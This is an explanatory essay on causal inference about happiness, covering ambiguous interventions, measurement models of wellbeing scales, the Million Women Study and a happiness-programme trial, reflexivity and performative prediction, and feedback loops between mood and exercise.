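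Whether a government can do the same depends on what the policies cost. Suppose that the three explanations of the dip in middle age are equally likely and only one is right. The policy aimed at the right one would be worth 10 units, and the other two would do nothing. If each policy costs 1, adopting all three is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and the government doesn't need to know why the dip occurs. If each costs 4, adopting all three loses 2, and picking one at random loses about 0.7 on average. Knowing which explanation is right would then be worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the government should try the policies in a few towns first if that costs less than 6.

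## Whether happiness can be treated as a single cause or effect

Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. In a made-up example, a person's risk score is LDL − HDL. Someone with an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60 has a total of 200 and a score of 80. If the total rises by 20, the score becomes 100 if the increase is in LDL and 60 if it is in HDL. The effect of the extra 20 on this person's heart therefore depends on which kind rises.

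In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call such a change ambiguous because people can make it in several ways with different consequences. They use the example of an imaginary population in which 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
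| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

About 48% of these people get heart disease. Drugs that gave everyone a medium total cholesterol level could lower that to 10% or raise it to 80%. A randomised trial of one such drug would produce one of these figures, but the results wouldn't show that another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. Adjustment can't help either, because nothing here is confounded. Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that changing the total while holding HDL fixed is just changing LDL.

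Life satisfaction may have the same problem. Maria's rating could rise from 6 to 7 because her back stopped hurting or because she gave up hoping for a better job. She might finally apply for one if the pain is gone, but she almost certainly won't if she has given up hope. So one more point of life satisfaction has no single effect on whether she changes jobs.

The ambiguity doesn't always matter. In another version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines give everyone with medium total cholesterol the same 30% risk of heart disease, whichever kind of cholesterol they have. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, though its effect on an illness that depends only on HDL is still unclear. Dong concludes that an intervention is well defined only relative to a particular outcome, and that some ambiguity is tolerable. Broad variables are often easier to measure and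 cover more cases. Two habitats with the same number of species may differ in stability because their species interact differently. But among habitats with similar interactions, diversity may be a good cause of stability. Likewise, life satisfaction could be a good enough cause among people whose ratings rise for similar reasons.

### What the answers have to do with happiness

A laboratory can separate the two kinds of cholesterol. Researchers have no such procedure for happiness, so they start with a model of how it relates to people's answers. In a reflective model, happiness causes the answers, much as heat causes the readings on several thermometers. Each answer Xᵢ is

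Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where η is the person's hidden level of happiness, λᵢ is how strongly that answer depends on it, and εᵢ is random error. In a formative model, the answers make up happiness, much as the prices of bread and rent make up a cost-of-living index:

η = Σ λᵢXᵢ + ε.

Researchers often support a reflective model with factor analysis, a technique for finding how few hidden variables could account for the correlations among the answers. In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) use this kind of evidence to argue for a single general factor of wellbeing, which they call "h". They report that a single factor fitted reasonably well in samples of patients, students and the general public. In a study of 7,521 people, fourteen aspects of wellbeing, such as vitality and optimism, were all considerably correlated.

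Factor analysis uses only the correlations among people's answers to a questionnaire. Those correlations can't show whether happiness helps people live longer, because they contain no information about how anything relates to death. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) shows that a factor model can fit equally well whether all the effects come from the hidden variable or from the separate items. Factor analysis also can't establish how many hidden causes there are. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) gives the example of intelligence tests. People who do well on one tend to do well on others, which could be due to one general ability or to many abilities that help each other develop.

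VanderWeele offers a way to test whether happiness acts as a single cause. If one hidden variable, η, underlies the survey answers and only η affects mortality, an answer that depends on η twice as strongly should be twice as strongly associated with mortality. He applied this test to the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Four of its five items were associated with mortality, but there was effectively no evidence of an association for the other, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". An item that reflected happiness only weakly should still have shown a weak association, so he rejects the idea that one hidden variable accounts for the results.

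Some evidence favours a single factor. Disabato and colleagues report that, in a sample of 7,617 people, different kinds of wellbeing had very similar correlations with a range of other measures, differing by 0.07 on average. This is more relevant than a single-factor model fitting the data well, because it compares how the kinds of wellbeing relate to other measures. Still, two things can have similar correlations with an outcome when only one of them affects it.

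VanderWeele's clearest example of a measure with parts that differ is social integration, or how connected someone is to other people. Researchers scored 76,362 American nurses in 1992 by adding up four items: attendance at religious services, membership of community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. They recorded who developed coronary heart disease by 2014. The most integrated quarter developed the disease at a 21% lower rate than the least integrated quarter (hazard ratio 0.79).

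When the researchers looked at the items one at a time, attending religious services more than once a week had a hazard ratio of 0.82, and the other items all had ratios close to 1. A health department that read only the overall result might set up card clubs, although the separate results give it no reason to. Confounding could explain even the result for religious services, since people who can attend that often may be healthier to begin with. "Religious services" is also a broad label, because services differ in length, content and what attendees are expected to do.

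VanderWeele concludes that both models are partly right. Researchers always combine answers into a score, and the answers always reflect something about people's lives, but it is a mistake to assume that they reflect a single quantity.

### Averaging over ways of being happy

A comparison of people with different scores can still mean something when there are many ways to reach each score. Let A be the score, Y the outcome, C whatever the researcher adjusts for, and K the particular way in which someone has come to have that score. K might record whether a person is a 7 because of good health or low expectations. VanderWeele's formula is

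Σ {E[Y | A = a, c] − E[Y | A = a*, c]} P(c) = Σ E[Yₖ | c] P(k | a, c) P(c) − Σ E[Yₖ | c] P(k | a*, c) P(c),

where the sum on the left runs over each value c of C, and those on the right run over each k and c. The left side is the ordinary adjusted difference between people who score a and people who score a*. The right side describes an imaginary trial. Among people who are alike in C, researchers give each member of one group a way of being a 7, drawn at random from the ways in which such people actually are 7s. They do the same with 6s for the other group, then compare the outcomes.

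In the cholesterol example, about 27% of people with a medium total have high HDL and 73% have high LDL. Their chance of heart disease is therefore 0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 80%, or about 61%. People with a low total have a 40% chance, so the "effect" of having a medium total instead of a low one is an increase of about 21 percentage points. This is an average of two different effects, and there may be no drug that produces it. A drug that raised only HDL would lower the risk by 30 points, and one that raised only LDL would increase it by 40.

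The formula assumes that the researcher has adjusted for everything that affects both K and the outcome, and that the score has no further connection with the outcome once K is known. VanderWeele lists four limits on its use:

- Researchers seldom know all the ways of reaching a score, so they can't say exactly what the average is an average of.
- For the same reason, nobody could run the imaginary trial.
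- The meaning of the result depends on C. A researcher who adjusts for exercise is no longer comparing ways of being a 7 that involve more exercise with ways of being a 6 that involve less.
- It is hard to judge whether a study has dealt with the confounders of K if nobody knows what K includes.

Body weight has the same difficulty. In British medical records covering 3.6 million people, those who had never smoked and had a body mass index of 30 died at a rate 1.21 times that of similar people with an index of 25. People can lower their index from 30 to 25 by dieting, exercising or having surgery, and probably by falling ill, so a surgeon can't use the figure to predict what an operation would achieve.

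VanderWeele still thinks such estimates are worth having. Researchers who refuse to interpret them causally usually leave readers to make vaguer causal interpretations of their own. The estimates can also help in choosing which programmes to try first. Some studies have found that a sense of purpose is more strongly associated with living longer than feelings of happiness are, which is a reason to start with programmes about purpose.

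### Why happiness is easier to handle as an outcome

Most of these difficulties disappear when happiness is the effect. If a trial randomly assigns people to run for half an hour three times a week, the researcher knows what the treatment is, and the average difference in happiness scores is an effect of the running whether or not the score corresponds to any single thing. VanderWeele says it is reasonable to average a scale's items if the people using the scale value them equally.

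Combining measures of happiness into a single score involves a judgement about what matters. Suppose a new job raises life satisfaction by 2 points and lowers daily mood by 1. Counting both equally gives a gain of 1 point. Someone who cares three times as much about mood would subtract 3 from 2 and get a loss of 1. Both calculations use correct estimates of the same two effects, and more data would not settle which weighting is right. It helps to publish the two effects separately.

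An outcome can also combine too many different things to be informative. Dong mentions a genetic study of homosexuality that grouped together everyone who had ever had sex with someone of the same sex. Critics said these people were very different from one another, so the associations with genes could be misleading. A study of what causes happiness could have the same weakness if its happiness score combined calm, excitement and pride.

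### Can anyone change happiness alone?

To learn what happiness itself does, researchers would have to change it and nothing else that affects the outcome. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed (changing several things at once) and soft. A soft intervention influences a variable without removing the influence of its usual causes, as when a gratitude course cheers someone up a little while her job and marriage continue to affect her mood.

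Dong points out that soft interventions can identify effects if researchers use them correctly. Suppose chance decides who takes a course, and the course raises life satisfaction by half a point and prevents one sick day a year. If the course affects health only through life satisfaction, and each point has the same effect in everyone, then a full point prevents two sick days a year. This holds even though many other things also affected people's satisfaction.

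Fat-handedness is a more serious problem. If the course also persuaded people to go to bed earlier, and the extra sleep accounted for 0.6 of the day saved, a one-point rise in life satisfaction would prevent only 0.8 of a sick day. Researchers could try to measure sleep and allow for it, but a course might also change how lonely, hopeful or calm people are, which is as hard to measure as happiness. Dong suspects that an intervention that breaks more than one of the conditions for an ideal one is unlikely to be much use, which fits Eronen's pessimism about interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. Eronen adds, as a separate difficulty, that results for groups don't carry over to individuals.

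In his later paper, Eronen proposes a minimal condition for measurement, that an answer is a valid measure of something only if that thing causes the answer. A thermometer meets this condition because temperature causes its reading. He thinks psychologists are seldom justified in assuming that their questionnaires meet it, because psychological concepts are so loose. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may be describing a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or a tendency to drift off the topic. If these have different causes and effects, Eronen argues, then impaired concentration is not a single thing that could cause the answers. He thinks wellbeing is similar.

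Eronen rejects the objection that a strong correlation between the answers and the thing being measured is enough. He argues that if both merely share a cause, the answers will stop tracking that thing as soon as something else changes it. This seems right, and his condition is hard to reject.

His conclusion doesn't follow so easily, however. Something can have parts with different effects and still cause the reading that measures it. For example, a blood test for total cholesterol responds to cholesterol, even though the total has no single effect on the heart. Happiness is less clear-cut because nobody has agreed on which parts to add up, but if a woman gets good news and rates her mood higher a minute later, her mood is a plausible cause of the rating.

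Eronen doesn't want to abandon the questionnaires. He distinguishes "hard" measurement, as in physics, from "soft" measurement, in which people put numbers on things. Soft measurements can be good for prediction. He cites Kaiser and Oswald, who found that people's ratings of their feelings often predict decisions such as changing jobs or moving house better than economic variables do. This doesn't show that the feelings behind the ratings cause the decisions, since a barometer also predicts storms without causing them. Eronen also says that the difference between psychology and physics is one of degree.

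People on an internet forum debated when a label that is useful for prediction can also be a cause. One essayist gave the example of "desert", which sums up a region's weather and helps predict next July's, though nobody can change a region's climate while leaving its geography alone. The essayist thought that explaining behaviour by personality type was worse, because the type is only a summary of the same behaviour. In a contrasting example, a programmer has typed the strength of gravity separately into every line of a rocket's software that needs it. The program has no single setting for gravity, but someone could change every copy and leave everything else as it was, so treating gravity as one variable does no harm.

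A reader replied that we can imagine a change without being able to make it. The reader added that personality could be a common cause of what someone does this year and next year, so using it to explain both wouldn't be circular. An animal's species also seemed like a mysterious essence until biologists found DNA. The reader thought that when many things correlate, they probably share causes, and that we can add these causes together and treat the sum as a variable, especially if the causes affect everything fairly evenly.

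Total cholesterol fails that last condition for heart disease because its parts have opposite effects on the disease. VanderWeele's test checks a similar condition, and the Satisfaction With Life Scale failed the test when the outcome was mortality. The scale might still pass for other outcomes, such as whether people stay in their jobs.

### What the numbers on the scale mean

Using happiness as an outcome avoids the problem of ambiguous interventions but still requires treating survey answers as numbers. Suppose everyone in one town rates their life 6, while in another half say 4 and half say 9. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the second town looks happier. But people might need a large improvement to go from 4 to 6 and only a small one to go from 6 to 9. If 4, 6 and 9 stood for true levels of 2, 7 and 9, the averages would be 7 and 5.5, and the first town would be happier.

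Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects much of the research. Economists often assume that true happiness h follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But an equally legitimate scale might stretch the upper end by using eʰ, whose average is

e^(μ + σ²/2).

On the stretched scale, a group's average depends on both its mean and its spread on the original scale. Suppose one group has μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 0 and σ = 1.5. The first is happier on the original scale, but the second is happier on the stretched scale, where the averages are about 2.0 and 3.1. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible.

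Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that such reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. They argue that people treat the steps as roughly equal, and found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined in German data. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) used the time people take to answer as evidence. Someone whose happiness is near the boundary between two answers should take longer to choose, so response times can reveal differences among people who give the same answer. Their results contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but broadly supported the conclusions researchers draw from them.

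The problem is less serious for some causal questions than for comparisons between countries. If exercise makes some people happier and nobody less happy, the average goes up on every scale that keeps the levels in the same order, and only the size of the effect depends on the scale. If exercise makes some people happier and others less happy, the direction of the average effect may also depend on the scale.

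People may also change how they use the scale. Maria might join a running club and feel better, but also meet people whose lives raise her idea of a 10. She could then answer 7, just as she did before joining, despite a real improvement. Randomising doesn't remove this error, because the treatment itself has changed what she means by 7.

One remedy is to have people rate a short description of an imaginary person's life as well as their own. If Maria gives the same description a 6 before joining the club and a 5 afterwards, her standards have probably risen by about a point, so her unchanged 7 for her own life understates her gain by about that much. This assumes that she judges herself and the imaginary person by the same standard. The method also doesn't settle whether a change of standards is an error. Life satisfaction is a judgement, and a man who comes to expect less of life and rates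 it higher may really be more satisfied with it.

### Causes of happiness and parts of it

A happiness scale can produce a false effect if some of its questions measure the supposed cause. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items, two of which ask how grateful people feel. A gratitude course that raised those two answers by a point each and changed nothing else would raise the average score by 0.2. A researcher might then report that gratitude makes people happier, even though the course only made them more grateful.

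This is a real risk because there are so many measures of wellbeing. Disabato and colleagues cite a review that counted 99, covering 196 aspects of wellbeing. The Oxford Happiness Scale includes kindness, a sense of humour and the appreciation of beauty, which many people would regard as possible causes of happiness. Depression research has a similar problem, since psychologists have treated hopelessness as both a symptom and a predictor of depression.

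The best protection is to choose the measure after choosing the question. A trial of exercise can use quite a broad measure of wellbeing, as long as it leaves out items about feeling fit. A study of whether kind people are happier needs a narrower one. Disabato and colleagues suggest "content-free" measures, such as life satisfaction and the frequency of pleasant feelings, which don't refer to any particular part of someone's life. But their list also includes self-esteem and vitality, which look more like possible causes.

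VanderWeele wants researchers to first define what they are measuring and explain how each item relates to that definition. He objects that one well-known scale of hope includes the item "I've been pretty successful in life". Success may well make people hopeful, but a person can be hopeful without it. Factor analysis won't reveal the mistake, because a strong cause of hope will usually correlate with hope.

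### Does happiness improve health?

Research on happiness and health runs into nearly all of these problems. In *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?*, Liu, Floud and colleagues (2016) used data from the largest study, the British Million Women Study. They analysed 719,671 women with a median age of 59, none of whom had heart disease, cancer, chronic lung disease or a past stroke. Each had answered "How often do you feel happy?" About 39% said most of the time, 44% said usually, and the other 17% said sometimes, rarely or never. Liu and colleagues classed this last group as unhappy. Over about the next ten years, 31,531 of the women died.

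| Adjusted for | Death rate of unhappy women, relative to women happy most of the time |
|---|---|
| Age only | 1.29 |
| Treatment for common illnesses, including depression | 1.21 |
| Personal characteristics, such as smoking, deprivation and exercise | 1.14 |
| How healthy the women said they were | 1.02 |
| Everything | 0.98 |

With all variables included, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.01. Liu and colleagues concluded that poor health makes women unhappy and also shortens their lives, and that happiness has no material direct effect on mortality.

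Diener, Pressman and Lyubomirsky, three psychologists who study happiness, objected in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Can 1 million women be wrong about happiness and life span?* They said that happy people smoke less, sleep better and exercise more, so a study that adjusts for these habits removes the effect happiness probably has through them. They compared this to estimating a hurricane's damage after controlling for wind speed. Happiness might also have affected the women's health during the six decades before the study began, and adjusting for health at 59 would remove that effect too.

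They also called the measure weak because it was a single question, number 306 of 316. This objection is less convincing. When Liu and colleagues asked the same question again about a year later, only 2% of the women who had been happy most of the time counted as unhappy. The answers also predicted mortality before the adjustments, so the question measured something.

The objection about habits is better, though it depends on the numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that happiness might act partly through smoking, but say that adjusting for most other habits made little or no difference. Adjusting for all the personal characteristics together, however, reduced the excess from 29% to 14%. These characteristics include both likely confounders, such as deprivation, and habits that happiness might influence, such as smoking, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from correcting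 for confounding and how much from removing an effect of happiness.

Self-rated health is even harder to interpret. If unhappy women describe their health as worse than it is, those who say "fair" will on average be healthier than happy women who say the same, which could hide a harmful effect of unhappiness. Liu and colleagues suspected this because, among women who reported fair or poor health, the unhappy ones had slightly lower mortality. They therefore gave more weight to women in good or excellent health, and found no excess mortality among the unhappy women in that group either.

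The study is strong evidence that a woman of 59 who often feels happy is no more likely to survive the next decade than one with the same health and habits who doesn't. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of happiness over a lifetime. VanderWeele recommends adjusting for earlier answers to the same questions and for earlier confounders, so that the estimate concerns more recent differences in happiness. Researchers could then adjust for a woman's smoking before her happiness changed without also removing the effect of any smoking that unhappiness caused later.

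The same question about what to adjust for arises in *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, a study of about 6,000 people. Each step up a five-step happiness scale was initially associated with a 15% lower death rate. Adjusting for psychological health and functioning reduced this to a statistically insignificant 6%, and the association disappeared after all the adjustments were made. But psychological health is so close to happiness that adjusting for it may almost amount to adjusting for happiness itself.

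The results also vary with the kind of happiness. *Living Healthier and Longer Lives* reports that, among nearly 8,000 British civil servants, people who were more satisfied with their lives had less heart disease, but people with more pleasant feelings did not. *Positive Affect Is Inversely Associated with Mortality in Individuals without Depression* reports that, in a Spanish sample of 4,753 people, only pleasant feelings were still associated with lower mortality after adjustment, and only marginally. Chance could explain some of this difference, and the studies measured different outcomes. But we would also expect such results if "happiness" covered several things with different effects.

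### The trial of a happiness programme

Two French researchers who commented on the Million Women Study called for randomised trials, the University of Oxford reported. Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues (2020) ran one with 155 adults in British Columbia, described in *Does Happiness Improve Health?*. A companion paper by Heintzelman, Kushlev and colleagues explains that they randomly assigned participants to a twelve-week programme or a waiting list. Fifty-five people were in the in-person version and 100 were in the online one.

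The programme began with people's values, strengths and goals, moved on to mindfulness and managing emotions, and ended with gratitude and relationships. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Can Happiness Make Us Healthier?*, the researchers left out sleep and exercise so that any health benefit would be more likely to come through happiness. The programme made people happier. *Scaling a Brief Digital Well-Being Intervention (the Big Joy Project)* reports that wellbeing rose by 0.30 standard deviations and pleasant feelings by 0.46, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people.

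People who had taken the programme reported fewer days of feeling sick in the past month than people on the waiting list. Among the 100 participants who also reported every week, those on the programme had fewer sick days, and improvements in wellbeing tended to come before the drop in sick days.

The trial found no clear effect on objective health. The average body mass index of people on the programme fell from 26.8 to 25.2, but the effect was not statistically significant. For someone 1.70 metres tall, that fall would be more than 4.5 kilograms, so the comparison was evidently too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers also measured blood pressure and found no evidence of an effect on it, according to the popular summary in Such Science's *Happiness and health*.

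Other trials of happiness programmes show a similar gap between people's reported feelings and other measures of health. In *Evaluation of a Seven-Week Web-Based Happiness Training to Improve Psychological Well-Being*, 147 employees either took an online course or joined a waiting list. The course raised happiness by 0.93 standard deviations and reduced reported stress by 0.64, but with one exception, the stress markers in their saliva didn't differ significantly between the groups. A family programme in Hong Kong, *Happy Family Kitchen II*, made people slightly happier but didn't improve their physical or mental quality of life, which was also self-reported.

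The British Columbia result has at least three explanations. The programme may have made people healthier. It may have made the same colds feel less unpleasant, which would still be a benefit. Or cheerful people who knew they had taken a happiness course may have remembered fewer sick days. The researchers favour an effect on symptoms, since pleasant feelings seem to help more with pain and colds than with weight, and they suggest measuring mucus and body temperature next time. Giving the comparison group some other weekly course would also help, because both groups would then expect to benefit.

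The programme was also fat-handed, since it taught people to improve their relationships, and company might protect health by itself. Researchers could test whether happiness is responsible by randomising several quite different programmes, such as a gratitude course, a social club and a gift of money, and dividing the reduction in sick days by the rise in happiness for each. If all three prevented about two sick days per point of happiness, researchers could reasonably speak of the effect of happiness on health. If they prevented four, one and none, a health service would do better to choose programmes by their effect on sick days than by their effect on happiness.

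## Whether findings survive people's reactions to them

Suppose a trial finds that running makes people in Maria's town happier, and hundreds of people take it up after reading about the trial in the local paper. The paths get crowded, some of the new runners wonder why they don't feel as good as they expected from the article, and the next trial finds a smaller effect. Astronomers don't have this problem, because publishing a finding about Neptune doesn't change its orbit. Social scientists call this problem reflexivity, meaning that beliefs, theories and measurements about people can change the people they describe.

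### Forecasts, labels, policies and questions

A forecast can cause the event it predicts. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads its customers to rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts can also make the predicted event less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay at home because forecasters have called her victory nearly certain. The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true.

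Labels can change the people who receive them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, and one of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. When the diagnosis became popular in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17. Hacking thought that patients were learning how someone with the disorder behaves, and that psychiatrists were then revising their description of it to match the patients. On a smaller scale, a man who learns that he is "depressed" could start to see his tiredness as a symptom.

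Policies can change the behaviour they rely on. In many countries unemployment had been low when inflation was high, which tempted governments to accept more inflation in exchange for more jobs. Suppose the unemployment rate, in per cent, is

6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

because employers take on more workers when prices rise faster than everyone had planned for. If people expect inflation of 2% and the government lets it reach 6%, unemployment falls to 4%. Once people expect 6%, unemployment goes back up to 6% and the country has higher inflation for nothing. The American economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson in 1976, in what economists now call the Lucas critique: a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their plans when the policy changes. An unexpected bonus might likewise cheer people up, but do much less for them once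 the government pays it every year.

Asking people one question can change how they answer another, even if they use the rating scale in the same way. In 2009 the polling company Gallup asked a random half of its American respondents about politics before asking them to rate their lives. The economist Angus Deaton found that the political questions lowered the average rating by more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers can fix this by moving the political questions to the end, but looping effects are harder to fix.

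### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy, because a forecast with any authority would itself change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon at about the same time, replied that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reactions (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

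Suppose Maria's gym posts a forecast of how full it will be on Monday evening, and members tend to stay away if they expect a crowd. When the manager announces that a share p of the places will be full, the share that actually fills is

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If he announces that the gym will be 80% full, some members stay at home and only 40% of the places fill. When he announces a share p, the share that actually fills is 0.8 − 0.5p. The forecast is correct only if the two are equal, and solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p gives a p of about 0.533, or 53% full.

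Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that there is always a forecast that matches the outcome even after people react to it, if small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right contains every point where the two are equal. The outcomes of all possible forecasts form an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right, which must meet the diagonal somewhere.

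The manager can find the number without algebra by announcing each week the share that filled the week before. Starting from 0.8, he would announce 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55 in the following weeks, and eventually settle at 0.533. Each error is half the size of the last, because any change in the forecast moves the share that fills by half as much in the opposite direction. If members reacted more strongly, so that f(p) = 1.3 − 1.5p, a forecast of 0.52 would come true. But a manager who started at 0.5 would go on to announce 0.55, 0.475 and 0.5875, moving further from 0.52 each week. So a correct forecast can exist even when this method of trial and error would never find it.

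Sometimes no single forecast can come true once it is announced. If everybody goes when the forecast is below a half and nobody goes otherwise, announcing 0.49 fills the gym and announcing 0.5 empties it. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2024), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, cite a critic who thinks social reactions are often this abrupt, which would mean that the 1954 argument seldom applies. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing announcements partly at random. If the manager tosses a coin each week between 0.49 and 0.5, the gym will be full half the time, which matches his average forecast. This doesn't help Maria, who reads each week that the gym will be about half full and finds it either full or empty. Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts of this kind may explain none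 of the variation in what happens.

Researchers in machine learning have since developed a theory of performative prediction, which covers models that affect the data they will later learn from. The original paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), asks when repeated retraining will settle down, as the gym's forecasts did. It is certain to do so if

ε < γ / β.

ε is how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the model's loss curves around its best setting, and β is how strongly the slope of that loss responds to changes in the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the gym manager scores his forecasts by squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each week. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails if the loss doesn't have the required shape, even when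 people react only slightly.

A model can be stable without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that the model helps to produce never give a reason to change it. If an app predicts who will enjoy running and invites only those people to join a club, its developers may never find out how many others would have enjoyed running too.

All of this answers Morgenstern better than it answers someone who doubts causal inference about people in general. The function f describes how an announcement affects attendance. The manager could learn it only because he had made several different announcements and seen what followed, so he needed causal inference to make his forecast come true.

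### Trying to be happy

If people read that happiness is good for them, they may try harder to be happy, which could make them less happy. Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein tested this in 2003 by playing people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is neither clearly cheerful nor clearly sad. They told some listeners to make themselves feel as happy as possible, and asked some to keep rating their happiness while the music played. Both instructions left people less happy than simply listening did. The researchers also surveyed 475 people about the New Year's Eve of the millennium. Those who had expected and prepared the most tended to be the most disappointed, but people who expect more have more room to be disappointed, even if their expectations do no harm.

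Iris Mauss and colleagues published two further studies in 2011. In a survey of 59 women, those who valued happiness more reported lower well-being and more symptoms of depression, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. In an experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 69 women to read one of two fake newspaper articles. One praised happiness, and the other made the same claims about accurate judgement. The women then watched either a film of a figure skater winning a gold medal or a sad film. Those who had read about happiness felt less happy than the others after the skating film, but not after the sad one. Mauss and colleagues thought that reading about the importance of happiness had made these women disappointed with themselves for not enjoying the skater's win more.

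The experiment had only about 17 women in each combination of article and film. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, and small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. Later results are mixed:

- Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon (2013) repeated the music experiment with a cheerful piece by Aaron Copland as well as the Stravinsky. People who tried to feel happier during the Copland ended up in a better mood than the other groups.
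- Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) found that students who pursued happiness more had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia. In Germany there was no clear link.
- Felicia Zerwas and colleagues (2024) studied 1,815 people and separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough. Only the worrying went with lower well-being.

The last two are surveys, and unhappy people have good reason to worry about their happiness, so low well-being may cause the worry. Together, the studies suggest that trying to be happy can backfire in some circumstances, but they don't support a general rule that it does.

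Monitoring also matters for research methods, because studies of happiness ask people how happy they are. In a randomised trial, this may bias the result only a little. Suppose a weekly questionnaire lowers everyone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points. Runners score 7.3 instead of 7.5 and non-runners score 6.8 instead of 7, so the effect of running is still half a point. The questionnaire distorts the result only if it affects the two groups differently, for instance by making runners check anxiously whether the running is working. Researchers can test for this by also choosing at random who gets the weekly questions.

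### When effects come back to their causes

Tamberg and colleagues, whose diagram of well-being has arrows running both ways, point out that a good friendship makes people feel better, which makes them put more effort into the friendship. Standard causal graphs can't represent this loop, because no variable in them can affect itself, even through other variables.

The blog post *Causal Explanations Considered Harmful* argues that psychology, economics and sociology are so full of feedback loops that anyone who says "A caused B" has left out the causal arrows that didn't suit them. Its main example is a theory that blames a change in Harvard's admissions policy for much of what happened to American society after the 1950s. The post is persuasive about theories that broad, but it accepts that smoking causes cancer, on the grounds that the arrows ignored in that case are very weak. The objection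 therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, which researchers can investigate case by case.

There are two common ways to handle loops. Suppose Maria's mood M, from 0 to 10, and her weekly hours of exercise E affect each other:

M = 4 + 0.5E and E = 0.4M.

She settles at 2 hours of exercise and a mood of 5. A friend then persuades her to do an hour more than she otherwise would, so E = 0.4M + 1. If her exercise each week depends on her mood the week before, this happens:

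| Week | Hours of exercise | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 5.62 |
| Eventually | 3.25 | 5.625 |

One solution is to treat each week's exercise and mood as separate variables. Exercise in week 1 affects mood in week 1, which affects exercise in week 2, and the arrows never return to an earlier week. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) argues that time order justifies leaving out cycles in many familiar graphs. But researchers have to measure often enough, because if they survey Maria once a year, the whole sequence happens between two questionnaires and the loop reappears within a single year's data.

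The other solution is to ignore the steps and model only where exercise and mood settle. Solving both equations together gives 3.25 hours of exercise a week and a mood of 5.625. If someone held Maria to exactly 3 hours a week, we would delete the equation for exercise and keep the one for mood, which gives a mood of 5.5. This is the same as erasing the arrows into exercise on an ordinary causal graph. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) works out when this deletion is legitimate for systems that change continuously. When the friend's encouragement first added an hour of exercise, Maria's mood rose by more than half a point because feeling better led her to exercise even more.

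An equilibrium model doesn't show how long Maria will take to reach equilibrium. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that different processes can end in the same equilibrium, so data on people who have already settled may not show which process they went through. There may also be no equilibrium. If an hour of exercise raised Maria's mood by 2 points and each point of mood added 0.6 hours of exercise, her mood and exercise would keep rising until something outside the equations, such as an injury, stopped them.

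Feedback loops can also hide an effect. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) uses a thermostat as one example of feedback. If a house has a good thermostat, the heater's output is highest on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees, so output and room temperature hardly correlate, even though the heater keeps the rooms warm. Similarly, if Maria goes running whenever she feels low, a survey might find no link between her running and her mood, or even a negative one, even if running lifts her mood.

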